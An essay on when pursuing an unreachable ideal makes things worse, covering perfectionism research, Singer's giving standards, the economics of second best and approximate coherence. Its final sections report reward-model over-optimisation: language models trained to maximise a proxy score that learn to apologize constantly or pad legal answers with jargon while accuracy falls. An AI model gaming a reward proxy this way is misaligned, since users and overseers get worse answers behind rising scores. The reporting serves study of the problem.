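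The next premise is that perfectionists are less likely to reach their goals. Clinical psychologists describe perfectionists who put off tasks, abandon them midway or avoid them completely because they fear failing. Others keep working at a task long after the extra effort has stopped being useful. The example closest to morality is scrupulosity, a condition in which people fear sin where there is none. According to one work that Benn cites, patients with severe and long-term scrupulosity often give in to the urge to commit the sin they fear, a little like the dieters who show the what-the-hell effect.

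Benn expects similar behaviour from people who accept a maximising theory. They might avoid finding out about other people's suffering, or refuse to make promises because each one adds a duty. They might spend so long looking for the most efficient charity that they never give anything, much as Professor Procrastinate, in a well-known example, would agree to review a book and never write the review.

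Benn concludes that a maximising theory itself gives its supporters reason to want people to believe that some good acts are optional. This belief in supererogation is supposed to work like the advice therapists give perfectionists, which is to keep aiming high but accept that some results below their best are good enough. People who held it would expect praise for doing more than their duty and no blame for doing only their duty.

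This mechanism differs from drop-out, where people decide that a standard isn't worth meeting. The philosopher J. O. Urmson had compared an over-demanding morality to Prohibition, when people got used to breaking one law and lost some respect for the law in general. Benn thinks the trouble comes from people taking the moral law too seriously, although some may find the anxiety unbearable and reject the theory.

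One apparent counterexample is the French village of Le Chambon-sur-Lignon, where people sheltered Jews during the Second World War and did not think they were going beyond their duty. Benn replies that the villagers felt unable to act otherwise, which is different from believing they had a duty to always do the best. That seems right, but Benn accepts that in some cases believing heroism is obligatory may do more good than believing it is optional.

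### High standards and fear of failure

Psychologists usually divide perfectionism into strivings and concerns. Perfectionistic strivings are very high personal standards and the drive to meet them. Perfectionistic concerns are worries about mistakes and about what other people will think of them. People who score high on one tend to score high on the other. Benn makes the same division, calling the two "positive" and "negative" perfectionism, and blames the harm on the negative kind.

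Two large reviews examine how both parts correlate with performance. Madigan (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Perfectionism and Academic Achievement*, pooled 37 studies of 8,901 students. Kim, Madigan and Hill (2025), in *Multidimensional perfectionism and sport performance*, pooled objective results, such as race times and scores, for about 4,600 people. The table gives the average correlations, on a scale from −1 to 1.

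| | Strivings | Concerns | Concerns, after removing their overlap with strivings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic achievement (Madigan) | .24 | −.08 | −.15 |
| Sport performance (Kim and colleagues) | .21 | .03 | −.07 |

These relationships are modest. A student whose strivings are one standard deviation above average could expect grades at about the 59th percentile. A student whose concerns are that far above average could expect grades at about the 47th percentile, or the 44th after removing the overlap with strivings. In sport, the simple correlation between concerns and performance is too close to zero to be statistically significant.

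The results for paid work are similar. *Perfectionism and work performance* (2025), a meta-analysis covering 9,560 people, found that perfectionistic strivings and concerns were both associated with longer hours, but only strivings were associated with better performance. The earlier *Is perfect good?* (2018) found no clear overall relationship between perfectionism and job performance.

So the evidence supports Benn's view that any harm comes from the concerns, but the harm to performance looks small. A moral theory that requires the best would presumably raise both people's standards and their fear of failing, so the relevant effect is that of strivings and concerns combined. Kim and colleagues estimate that athletes who are one standard deviation higher on both perform 0.17 standard deviations better, because strivings add 0.24 and concerns subtract only about 0.06. The combined effect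 on performance at work was also positive.

Perfectionists may still reach fewer of their own goals. But as with the hospitals, a high failure rate proves little, because consequentialists care about how much good people do. Benn needs to show that perfectionists achieve less, not just that they miss their goals more often.

Benn could answer that a belief in supererogation would produce high standards without the fear, which is better than having both. On the sport figures, lowering concerns by one standard deviation would improve performance by about 0.06 standard deviations. Lowering strivings by only a quarter of a standard deviation would cancel that gain (0.24 × 0.25 = 0.06). If people aim even a little lower once they believe that the best is optional, they may end up doing less good. (This treats the correlations as causes, so it is only a rough illustration.)

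### What the averages leave out

Some results are more favourable to Benn. In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues found that the correlation between strivings and performance was about 0.13 lower for each extra point in a sample's average concerns on a five-point scale. High standards may therefore stop helping people who are very afraid of failure. But in one study of students learning a new basketball task, strivings were associated with more improvement when concerns were high.

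Failure may also bring out problems that stay hidden while things go well. In a 2005 experiment that Kim and colleagues describe, 30 college athletes did a balancing task. Neither part of perfectionism was related to their performance until the researchers gave some of them false negative feedback, after which both parts were associated with worse performance. This is relevant to a morality whose standard people fail to meet almost every day. But the experiment was very small, and a later one with 68 student athletes on exercise bikes found no significant difference between people with higher and lower strivings before or after false feedback that they had failed.

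Questionnaires about strivings may also mix up high standards with perfect ones. Kim and colleagues mention work by Patrick Gaudreau and colleagues that separated the two. Students who pursued excellence did better academically, while the pursuit of perfection predicted worse results. If this holds up, the positive correlations for strivings may come mostly from people who want to do very well rather than perfectly. The finding would then be much better evidence for Benn than the figures for concerns, because it is about how high the standard is. Nobody had yet tested the idea in sport when Kim and colleagues wrote.

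The studies also tend to miss people who gave up. Marathon times cover only people who entered and finished the race, and grades mainly cover students who took the exam. These samples are therefore badly suited to detecting avoidance, which is central to Benn's argument. Madigan cites a meta-analysis of 43 studies in which people with stronger concerns procrastinated more and those with stronger strivings procrastinated less. Concerns also go with considerably more burnout, according to another meta-analysis, *Multidimensional Perfectionism and Burnout*. Procrastination could do more damage in charitable giving than at school, because giving has no equivalent of an exam date.

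But poor performance may cause some of the concerns. Of the 37 studies in Madigan's review, 36 took measurements at a single point in time. The other followed students for nine months and found that strivings predicted later achievement but concerns did not, while achievement predicted later levels of both. The clearest negative correlation in the review, −.16, came from a scale that measures whether students feel they fall short of their own standards, and students with bad grades have good reason to feel that way.

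"Socially prescribed perfectionism", the belief that other people expect one to be perfect, is probably the measure most like an external moral demand. Its correlation with performance was −.04 among students and −.02 in sport, neither statistically distinguishable from zero.

### Wrong acts that nobody should blame

None of these studies measured moral conduct, and a belief about morality is not a personality trait. An anxious person who accepts a maximising theory may feel guilty all the time, while a relaxed person who accepts it may fall short every day without worrying.

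A consequentialist can also question the link between obligation and sanctions, because blaming somebody is an act with its own consequences. Suppose criticising donors for choosing the second-best charity makes them give less the following year. Maximising consequentialism then implies that critics should keep quiet, even though the donors acted wrongly. By the same reasoning, donors should not punish themselves with guilt if it makes them less generous. This weakens Benn's argument, though perhaps not by much, because few people can stop feeling guilty just because guilt is unhelpful.

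A maximising theory also doesn't have to treat every failure alike. *Must We Be Perfect?*, a paper that rejects supererogation, introduces the term "subobligation" for a good act that falls slightly short of what morality requires. If someone ought to give £100, giving £90 could be a subobligation, but giving nothing would not be. The standard is then graded, so someone who has missed the best act still has a reason to choose the next best. This may not relieve a perfectionist, since perfectionists tend to overlook their partial successes.

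### Singer on how much to ask for

The philosopher Peter Singer has defended one of the most demanding standards of giving. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), he argued that people who can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance ought to do so. By this standard, well-off people would have to keep giving until another gift meant sacrificing something about as important as the harm it prevented.

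In *Practical Ethics* (1979), Singer considers the objection that demanding so much will backfire. People who can't do all that morality requires may give nothing, whereas they might make a real effort to meet a more realistic standard. Singer replies that even if this prediction is accurate, it doesn't show that the principle is false. If asking for less would raise more money, people who accept the principle should publicly ask for less. They would still know that they themselves ought to give more, and might do so. Singer sees no inconsistency, because both their public request and their own giving are meant to reduce poverty as much as possible.

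Singer suggested a public standard of 10 per cent of income, which is more than a token gift but not so much that only a saint would give it. In *The Life You Can Save* (2009), he proposed about 5 per cent for people who are financially comfortable, and a larger share for the very rich.

Suppose a campaign reaches 1,000 people who each earn £40,000 a year. If it asks them for half their income, 20 agree, and it raises £400,000. If it asks for 10 per cent, 250 agree, and it raises £1 million. At 5 per cent, 400 agree, but the total falls to £800,000. In these invented figures, as with the pollution limits, the strictest standard produces the worst result.

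The comparison assumes that people who refuse give nothing, but a request for half might persuade some of them to give a little. If each of the 980 people who refused to give half their income gave £1,000 instead, the campaign would raise £1.38 million, more than it raised by asking for 10 per cent. A fair comparison of public standards would therefore have to count any smaller gifts from people who refused.

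People's idea of a reasonable gift depends on what others give. In his 1972 article, Singer pointed out that if a society regards a rich man who gives 5 per cent of his income as very generous, a call to give half will sound absurd. A demand that fails this year may still change what people think is normal in ten years. Singer thought that where best to draw the line between duty and generosity was an empirical question, and a very difficult one.

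### Right acts and useful beliefs

In reply, Singer distinguishes what makes an act right from what people should teach or aim at. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick had discussed a similar distinction in the pursuit of happiness. People who think constantly about their own happiness tend to be less happy than people absorbed in something else. That is a reason to stop thinking about it, but happiness may still be worth having.

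Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), distinguished whether a moral theory is true from whether people ought to try to believe it. If believing a theory leads people to act worse by its own standard, the theory implies that they should try to believe something else. Parfit called such a theory "self-effacing". It may still be true, just as a diagnosis may be correct even if the patient would recover faster without hearing it.

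Benn accepts this distinction for the sake of argument, so the conclusion about maximising consequentialism is limited. At most, the theory's supporters have reason to hope that people believe in supererogation, even though no act is supererogatory under the theory.

Someone who accepts a self-effacing theory would have to believe that the best act is obligatory while trying to believe that it isn't. Alternatively, a few people could know the truth and teach everybody else something more useful, which Sidgwick was willing to defend in some circumstances. Bernard Williams called this arrangement "Government House" utilitarianism, after the residences of British colonial governors. It conflicts with John Rawls's "publicity condition", which requires that people be able to acknowledge their moral principles openly.

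Singer's position avoids some of this because he published the demanding principle and the modest standard together. But readers who know that 10 per cent is a compromise may still feel pressure to meet the higher demand.

Benn's remedy may also go further than necessary. A person can believe that the best act is always the right one, plan to give 10 per cent, and criticise only those who give less than that. This doesn't require a false belief. If this approach reduces the fear of failure as well as a belief in supererogation would, then Benn's argument shows only that consequentialists should be careful about what they demand and whom they blame, and most of them would agree. If knowing that anything short of the best is wrong makes people anxious whatever others say to them, Benn's objection is stronger. The perfectionism studies don't show which of these is true, because none of them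 changed what people believed about morality.

The argument has more force against some other theories. Rule consequentialists, for example, hold that an act is wrong if it breaks the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. On that view, the effects of believing in an obligation help to determine whether the obligation exists. If people do less good when they think the best is compulsory, some good acts are optional, and nobody has to pretend that they are. Benn makes the same point about contractualism, which bases morality on principles that people could agree to. Neither version of the argument determines how much morality should require, and Benn deliberately leaves that open. A duty to give 30 per cent of one's income would leave room for supererogation, just as a duty to give 5 per cent would.

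## Coming closer to an ideal without reaching it

Getting as close as possible to an ideal you can't reach can make things worse, though it sounds safe even to someone who thinks the best act goes beyond duty. It made things worse at the hospital that emptied its waiting room without having free beds in the wards. Economists proved a general theorem about such cases in the 1950s, and philosophers have since argued about what it means for personal duties, political reform and rational belief.

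### The theory of second best

Economists describe an ideally efficient economy by a set of conditions that hold in every market. One is that buyers' trade-offs match producers' trade-offs. If growers can produce two coconuts for the cost of a pound of apples, buyers should also be willing to swap a pound of apples for two coconuts. Wiens (2015), in *Assessing Ideal Theories*, imagines a coconut monopoly that charges so much that buyers swap a pound of apples for just one. People would be better off with more coconuts and fewer apples. (Wiens has this shift the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

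In 1956 Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that when one of the conditions for an ideal economy cannot be met, the others, "although still attainable, are, in general, no longer desirable". If a monopoly can't be broken up, for example, keeping all other prices at their ideal levels is not generally the right policy. Without studying the particular economy, nobody can tell whether meeting more of the conditions would improve it.

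Wiens (2019) explains the proof in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*. Let F be total welfare and let G describe the limits on production. Let Fᵢ and Gᵢ be the effects on F and G of a little more of good i, and let good n be a reference good. At the ideal, Fᵢ/Fₙ = Gᵢ/Gₙ for every good i. Lipsey and Lancaster added a constraint that makes this equation fail for one good, then maximized welfare under that constraint. In the new solution, the equations for the other goods contain an extra factor, which equals 1 only in special cases. These are cases of "separability", which roughly means that the amount of one good doesn't affect the trade-offs among the others.

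*A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best* (Gradoz, 2025) recounts Lancaster's illustration of an economy with three sectors. One sector is competitive, one is a monopoly that nobody can change, and one is a monopoly whose price the government sets. The best price for the regulated monopoly is generally above its cost, because charging only the cost would probably draw customers away from the other monopoly, which already sells too little.

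*Theory of Second Best*, an encyclopedia entry, traces the idea to Vilfredo Pareto at the start of the twentieth century. Lipsey and Lancaster later showed that many known cases were examples of one theorem.

### A polluting monopoly

A market with two faults can show how an improvement does harm. Suppose a monopoly sells a product, and buyers will take Q units at a price of 10 − Q. Each unit costs the firm 2 to make and causes pollution damage worth 4, which the firm doesn't pay for. The firm sells less because it is a monopoly, but more because it doesn't pay for the pollution.

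The firm's profit is (10 − Q − 2) × Q, which is highest when it sells 4 units at a price of 6. The full cost of a unit, including the damage, is also 6, so this happens to be the best output for society. Buyers value the 4 units at 32, and the units cost society 24, for a net benefit of 8.

Suppose a regulator introduces perfect competition. The price falls to 2 and sales rise to 8 units. Buyers value the 8 units at 48, but they cost society 48, so the net benefit is 0. Each of the extra units costs society 6 and is worth less than that to its buyer.

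| Reform | Price | Units sold | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Competition only | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Pollution tax of 4 only | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Competition and the tax | 6 | 4 | 8 |

The monopoly's low sales had been offsetting the missing pollution tax. A tax without competition also does harm, because the monopolist was already selling no more than it should, and the tax makes it sell less. Introducing competition gradually doesn't help either. Just enough competition to raise sales to 5 units would reduce the net benefit to 7.5, and at 6 units it would fall to 6.

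The two faults cancel exactly only because of the numbers in this example. If the damage per unit is d, the net benefit is 24 − 4d under the monopoly and 32 − 8d under competition. Breaking up the monopoly helps when d is below 2 and does harm when it is above 2. The theorem shows such losses are possible but doesn't show how common they are.

### When the regulator knows very little

Regulators may not know how large the damage is, let alone how one market affects all the others. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1977 that if they can't tell in which direction to depart from the ideal rule, they should follow it. Suppose the ideal rule is no tax on some good, but faults elsewhere make the best tax either 2 or −2 (a subsidy), with equal probability. Suppose the welfare loss is the square of the distance from the best tax. With no tax, the loss is 4 in both cases. With a tax of 1, it is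 1 or 9, which averages 5.

Lipsey, in *Generality versus Context Specificity*, replies that this is really an argument for leaving things as they are. If the tax is already 3, and the best tax is equally likely to be 1 or 5, the same arithmetic supports keeping it at 3. Lipsey also rejects the assumption that losses keep growing faster as a tax moves away from its best level. Even an extremely high tax on peanuts can't reduce a country's welfare to zero, because once nobody buys peanuts, raising the tax further changes nothing. Ng, in *Theory of Third Best*, doesn't dispute the general theorem but answers that piecemeal policies can still be useful.

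Lipsey seems to be right about regulators who know nothing, but most know something. A regulator who knows that the great majority of products cause little pollution has good reason to favour competition as a rule and look for exceptions. Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, also thinks practical advice is possible, as long as it aims at something narrower than the welfare of the whole community.

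### The review that never gets written

In 1986 the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described a case in which a person's own future behaviour prevents the best outcome. An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person for the job and could write the review on time. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it. If he declines, the editor will find another reviewer, who will do a decent job.

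PhilPapers' *Actualism and possibilism in ethics* defines a class of cases in which doing something well is best, not doing it is second best, and doing it badly is worst, but the person would in fact do it badly. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), someone invited to an ex-partner's wedding could accept and behave pleasantly, but would in fact get drunk and ruin the day if they went.

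The professor does the first half of what the ideal requires by accepting, and this brings about the worst outcome. Actualists think he ought to decline, because his duties depend on what he would actually do. Possibilists think he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course open to him.

Possibilists object that actualism lets people off too easily, since it allows the professor to use his own laziness as an excuse for saying no. Actualists reply that if he accepts, the author and the editor will be left without a review, even though he could have written one.

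Jackson and Pargetter were actualists, and they accepted the view's odd consequence that the professor ought to accept and write the review, but ought not to accept. In *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, the philosopher Yishai Cohen traces the debate to an argument that utilitarianism is incoherent. A duty to do two things together seems to include a duty to do each of them, but accepting is worth something only if the review follows, so a duty to do both need not include a duty to accept without writing it.

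Cohen also discusses securitism, the view that what the professor ought to do depends on what he can make sure of now. On this view, he ought to accept if some plan he could adopt today would get the review written, and otherwise he ought to decline.

*Probabilism* offers a different answer for people who think free choice requires an open future. On that view, there may not yet be a fact about what the professor would do, only a chance that he would write the review. Suppose a review by him is worth 10, one by somebody else is worth 6 and no review is worth 0. If he goes by the average outcome, he should accept only if he has more than a 60 per cent chance of writing it.

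The disagreement matters less when somebody else has to decide. An editor who knows the professor's habits should ask another reviewer, and a possibilist can agree while still blaming the professor.

### Ideals as targets for reform

Political philosophers disagree about whether a description of a perfectly just society can guide reform in an unjust one. Amartya Sen argued that people don't need such a description to compare two reforms, and that having one may not help them. In his example, someone who prefers red wine to white may prefer either to a mixture, even though the mixture is closer to red wine than white wine is.

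A. John Simmons and some other philosophers think that reforms should put a society on a path to the ideal. This view could justify a step that makes things worse for a while. Suppose the damage in the pollution example is 3 per unit instead of 4. The net benefit is then 12 under the monopoly, 8 under competition, and 12.5 with competition and a pollution tax. A reformer might accept the fall from 12 to 8 to reach 12.5 later. But if the tax might never come and the reformer can't undo the first step, that step raises the expected net benefit only if the tax has at least about an 89 per cent chance of passing.

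In *Assessing Ideal Theories*, Wiens argues that many philosophers are wrong to apply the theorem whenever an ideal theory makes unrealistic assumptions. John Rawls, for example, assumed that citizens have a sense of justice, and derived principles that include equal basic liberties and the "difference principle", which allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. Lipsey and Lancaster's proof applies if a society leaves one of these principles unmet, for whatever reason. If citizens don't have equal basic liberties, satisfying the difference principle isn't necessarily an improvement. But the proof doesn't show that the principles fail just because real citizens lack a sense of justice.

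So the theorem is no objection to aiming at an ideal that a society can reach. Wiens doubts that anyone could show that ideals in general are unreachable. But people who defend an ideal as a target often say that getting closer to it is worthwhile even if nobody reaches it, and the theorem undermines that defence. They need evidence that the ideal is reachable, or that the particular steps they recommend would make things better.

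David Estlund defends theories of justice that people may never live up to, but he accepts a similar warning that when several things are desirable together and one is missing, the others may no longer be valuable. Estlund also suggested to Wiens a case where getting closer to the ideal is safe. A doctor prescribes an ounce each of two medicines and confirms that, up to an ounce, more of either is always better than less. A patient who can't take the full dose should still take as much as possible.

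Wiens later applied the theorem to principles of justice, using a model in which a society's value is the product of its equality (e), freedom (f) and security (s). Each runs from 0 to 1, and freedom can be at most 1 − e²s². Value is highest when freedom is about 0.67 and equality and security are both about 0.76. Wiens derives one rule for balancing freedom against security and another for balancing freedom against equality, and concludes that a society that must break one rule should not follow the other. But both rules reduce to f = 2e²s², so breaking one always breaks the other. The model is therefore a poor illustration of a theorem about conditions that people could still meet, and Lancaster's three sectors illustrate it better.

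Wiens points out that if an obstacle limits how much equality a society can have, the rule for balancing freedom against security stays the same. Surprising departures from the ideal come from obstacles that force two things out of balance, as the coconut monopoly does with prices.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that in one sense the best achievable state may always be the closest one to the ideal, provided that states are described by the things that are valuable in themselves and that more of each is always better. In the pollution example, a regulator who looked at net benefit instead of the number of firms would never have thought that competition brought the market closer to the ideal. But to measure closeness this way, people must already know how much each shortfall matters, so the ideal alone gives them little guidance.

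*Against Ideal Guidance* (Wiens 2014) had gone further, arguing that ideals provide no information about which principles to follow in unjust conditions. Wiens (2022) answers a critique by Eva Erman and Niklas Möller. Wiens suggests in a 2025 book that models of ideal societies are still useful for interpreting political concepts, though not for guiding action.

### Beliefs that almost add up

Many philosophers think that a rational person's degrees of belief are "coherent", meaning that they obey the rules of probability. Someone who is 60 per cent confident that it will rain tomorrow and also 60 per cent confident that it won't is incoherent, because the two add up to 120 per cent. Nobody can keep thousands of beliefs perfectly coherent, and the theory of second best raises the worry that becoming a little more coherent might not be worth the effort.

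In 2017 Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel argued that coming closer to an ideal without reaching it is worthwhile if people do it in the right way. One common measure of inaccuracy penalizes each belief by the square of its distance from the truth, where 1 is true and 0 is false. The table shows the total penalty for the two beliefs about rain.

| Belief in rain | Belief in no rain | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it stays dry |
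|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.520 | 0.520 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.363 | 0.663 |

Moving both beliefs from 0.60 to 0.55 improves accuracy whatever the weather. De Bona and Staffel proved that, for a broad class of accuracy measures, any move straight towards the nearest coherent set of beliefs is certain to improve accuracy, provided that the same measure defines "nearest".

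The last row shows why the direction matters. Its two beliefs add up to 1.05, so they are closer to coherence than two beliefs of 0.55, but if it stays dry, they are less accurate than the beliefs the person started with.

Becoming more coherent can also reduce the amount people are certain to lose when they bet on their beliefs. Someone who is 60 per cent confident that it will rain and 60 per cent confident that it won't might pay 60p for each of two bets, one paying £1 if it rains and the other £1 if it doesn't. They would spend £1.20 to win £1, a certain loss of 20p. If they were 55 per cent confident of each, they would lose only 10p. De Bona and Staffel later showed that people can get closer to coherence in a way that brings both benefits.

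Konek, in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, thinks Staffel's version of the argument needs a small change. *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2021) raises a more serious objection. When incoherent people update their beliefs by the usual rule for probabilities, they may become more or less coherent depending on what evidence they happen to get. Luck would then partly determine who counts as more rational. Daoust (2024) adds that philosophers of knowledge have adopted the general lesson of second best without explaining how its mathematical model applies to rules for belief.

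### Changing the parts together

The safe move in the rain example changes both beliefs at once, whereas the regulator in the pollution example removed the monopolist's mark-up without raising the pollution tax. If the regulator had reduced the mark-up gradually and raised the tax by the same amount, the price would have stayed at 6 and the net benefit at 8 throughout. With damage of 3 per unit, a similar gradual reform could raise the net benefit from 12 to 12.5 without the fall to 8. The professor could likewise accept only if the editor agrees to check a draft every week, assuming the weekly checks would get him to write.

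Partial progress can do harm in these cases because the parts of the ideal depend on one another. Competition is worth more when polluters pay for the damage, and accepting an invitation is worth more when the review follows. By contrast, a town with a leaking library roof and a broken street lamp gains from repairing either one, whether or not it repairs the other. But dependence doesn't always make partial progress harmful. If the pollution damage were only 1 per unit, competition would raise the net benefit from 20 to 24 even without a tax.

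## Language models trained hard on a reward score

Engineers train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write answers that get a high score. The early steps towards this ideal usually improve the answers, but later ones can make them worse even though the score is still rising.

### A score with no ceiling

AI companies collect human comparisons of answers because nobody can write down a formula for a good one. A person reads a question and two answers, then picks the better answer. Engineers use many thousands of these choices to train a reward model, a program separate from the language model that gives any answer a score. The gap between two answers' scores determines the predicted chance that a person would prefer the first. Under the usual formula, 1/(1 + e^−gap), a lead of 1 point means a 73 per cent chance and a lead of 3 points means a 95 per cent chance.

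Engineers can use the score in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In best-of-n sampling, the model stays the same but writes n answers to each question, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

The target is answers that people would want, and the reward model's score is a proxy for it. American schools could in principle reach 100 per cent proficiency, but a reward score has no highest value. Maximising the score is therefore an ideal standard that no language model can fully meet.

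Hospital managers who faced an impossible standard could pay the fine and stop trying. A language model can't stop its own training, and the algorithm keeps adjusting it towards higher scores for as long as the engineers let it run. The harm therefore comes from continuing to push the score up, rather than from giving up as in drop-out.

All-or-nothing rewards produce the closest thing to drop-out. GRPO, a common training method, compares each answer's reward with the average for several answers to the same question. If all of them fail, none is above average, and the model learns nothing from that question. A reward score mostly avoids this because it nearly always ranks some answers above others.

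*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Training on those scores led the language model to apologize persistently, and the training run collapsed.

### An experiment with a "gold" judge

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured the general pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Checking whether answers were improving would have taken a huge number of human judgements, so they used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and they used its choices to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and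 tracked the gold model's scores for those answers.

At first both scores rose. Then the gold score peaked and fell while the proxy score went on rising.

One question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers according to a small proxy model was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. The proxy's best of 100 was about a tornado and scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model.

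The pattern is much smoother when averaged over many questions. The researchers measured optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which shows how far the probabilities of different answers have moved from those of the starting model. For best-of-n sampling, it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of this divergence, two simple curves describe the gold score R, counted from the starting model's average:

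- for best-of-n sampling, R = d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α sets how fast the answers improve at first, and β sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce the gains. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, where the gold score is α²/4β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve peaks at d = 2 with a gold score of 1.

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | Gold score |
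|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 22,000 | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, a company that generated 60,000 answers to each question would do 6,000 times as much work as one that generated 10, and get a worse result. The gains would disappear at d = 4, which takes about 24 million answers per question.

The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero about 2.7 times further out. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.7, with a gold score of 1.36, and the gains are gone at d = 7.4. (This formula can't be right very close to the starting model, where it gives an infinitely steep rise.)

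The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β. Training on more comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models learned almost nothing. A language model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at nearly the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, so over-optimisation was no worse in the larger of these two models.

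The main weakness is the gold model. For the riddle, the best of 30,000 answers described a pothole, and the gold model scored it higher (0.55) than the sponge, a ranking few people would agree with. The experiment measures only how far the proxy departs from the gold model, so it can't show how far the gold model itself departs from what people want. The two models also had the same basic design and may share some mistakes. If a language model exploited those shared mistakes, the gold score would not show the damage, and the real peak would come earlier than the measured one.

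### Checks with other judges and with correct answers

Later studies have found a similar rise and fall with different judges. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models on medical and scientific questions, each with a list of criteria. A cheap language model marked each answer against the list, and the reward was the share of criteria the answer met. Every 20 training steps, a stronger model from another company marked answers to a separate set of questions.

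On the medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score climbed to 72 per cent. On the science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. A constant bias towards harshness or generosity in the stronger judge could not explain these declines. But the stronger judge is still a language model, and its errors may have changed as the answers changed.

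*Better Call Reward* (2026) avoids this problem because its legal questions have known correct answers. Training raised the proxy reward but cut accuracy on 320 test questions by 43 percentage points. The model went from right to wrong on 141 of them and from wrong to right on only 4. Its answers became longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. The proxy reward was rising, so this was not drop-out, although the paper's subtitle uses the term "strategic abstention" for the behaviour.

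The decline started very early in the 476 training steps. On a smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy was 50 per cent at step 15, 44 at step 30 and 33 at step 45, so any period in which training helped must have been short. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains that a flawed proxy can produce several patterns, including steady improvement and immediate decline. For example, if a reward model gives every answer 5 points too many, it still ranks the answers perfectly, so picking the one with the highest score does no harm.

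A reward model that does well on a test may also be a poor one to train on. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) compared short-story judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that give only the verdict. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a large gold judge about human-written stories. But when the researchers used the judges to train story-writing models, the verdict-only judges led to better peak results in seven of eight matched comparisons.

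In one run, the gold judge's rating of stories by a model trained with a reasoning judge peaked at 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. By then, stories by a model trained with the same kind of judge, but without any special training for the judge, were rated higher, at 542.

The comparison between the two kinds of judge is uncertain. The gold judge was itself a verdict-only model, so it may have shared the other verdict-only judges' preferences. The researchers also trained the two kinds by different methods, and a follow-up with another judge was inconclusive. Still, the falling ratings show that high accuracy on ordinary stories didn't protect a judge from exploitation.

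### Ordinary errors and enormous ones

Average accuracy can be misleading because optimisation selects the cases where the reward model is most wrong. So in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's model, where the proxy equals the target plus an error, the result of optimisation depends heavily on the error's "tail", or how common very large errors are.

Suppose the true quality of possible answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the engineer keeps only answers whose proxy score is at least m. A perfect answer needs an error of at least m − 1 to be kept, and a worthless one needs an error of at least m.

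With a light tail, the chance of an error larger than x might be e^(−2x). A perfect answer is then about 7.4 times as likely as a worthless one to reach the minimum score m, whether m is 2 or 200. With a heavy tail, the chance might fall in proportion to 1/x^2.5. The perfect answer is then 5.7 times as likely to reach m when m is 2, but only 1.03 times as likely when m is 101. At 101, the perfect answer needs an error above 100 and the worthless one needs an error above 101, which are almost equally likely.

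| Lowest proxy score kept (m) | Average quality, light tail | Average quality, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| 11 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| 101 | 0.66 | 0.50 |

Raising the threshold from 2 to 101 is wasted effort with the light tail, and with the heavy tail it loses nearly all of the gain from the first selection.

Even with the heavy tail, quality doesn't fall below 0.50, the average without selection. As long as the error is unrelated to quality, a better answer is always at least as likely to be selected as a worse one. Optimisation can leave people worse off than at the start only if the reward model makes its largest errors on bad answers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the damage can then be unlimited, even if the errors average zero at every level of quality. The reward model that gave apologies high scores had a fault of this kind, since an apology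 in place of an answer is useless.

A simulation in the same paper illustrates how large the loss can be. An algorithm recommends content to a user, and its proxy for satisfaction underestimates how quickly the user becomes addicted. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the correlation between the proxy and true satisfaction was 0.8. The version with the best proxy score had a true satisfaction of 986, while the highest true satisfaction of any version was 56,539.

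These are results about mathematical models, and nobody can see the far tail of a real reward model's errors before optimisation reaches it.

### When a weaker agent does better

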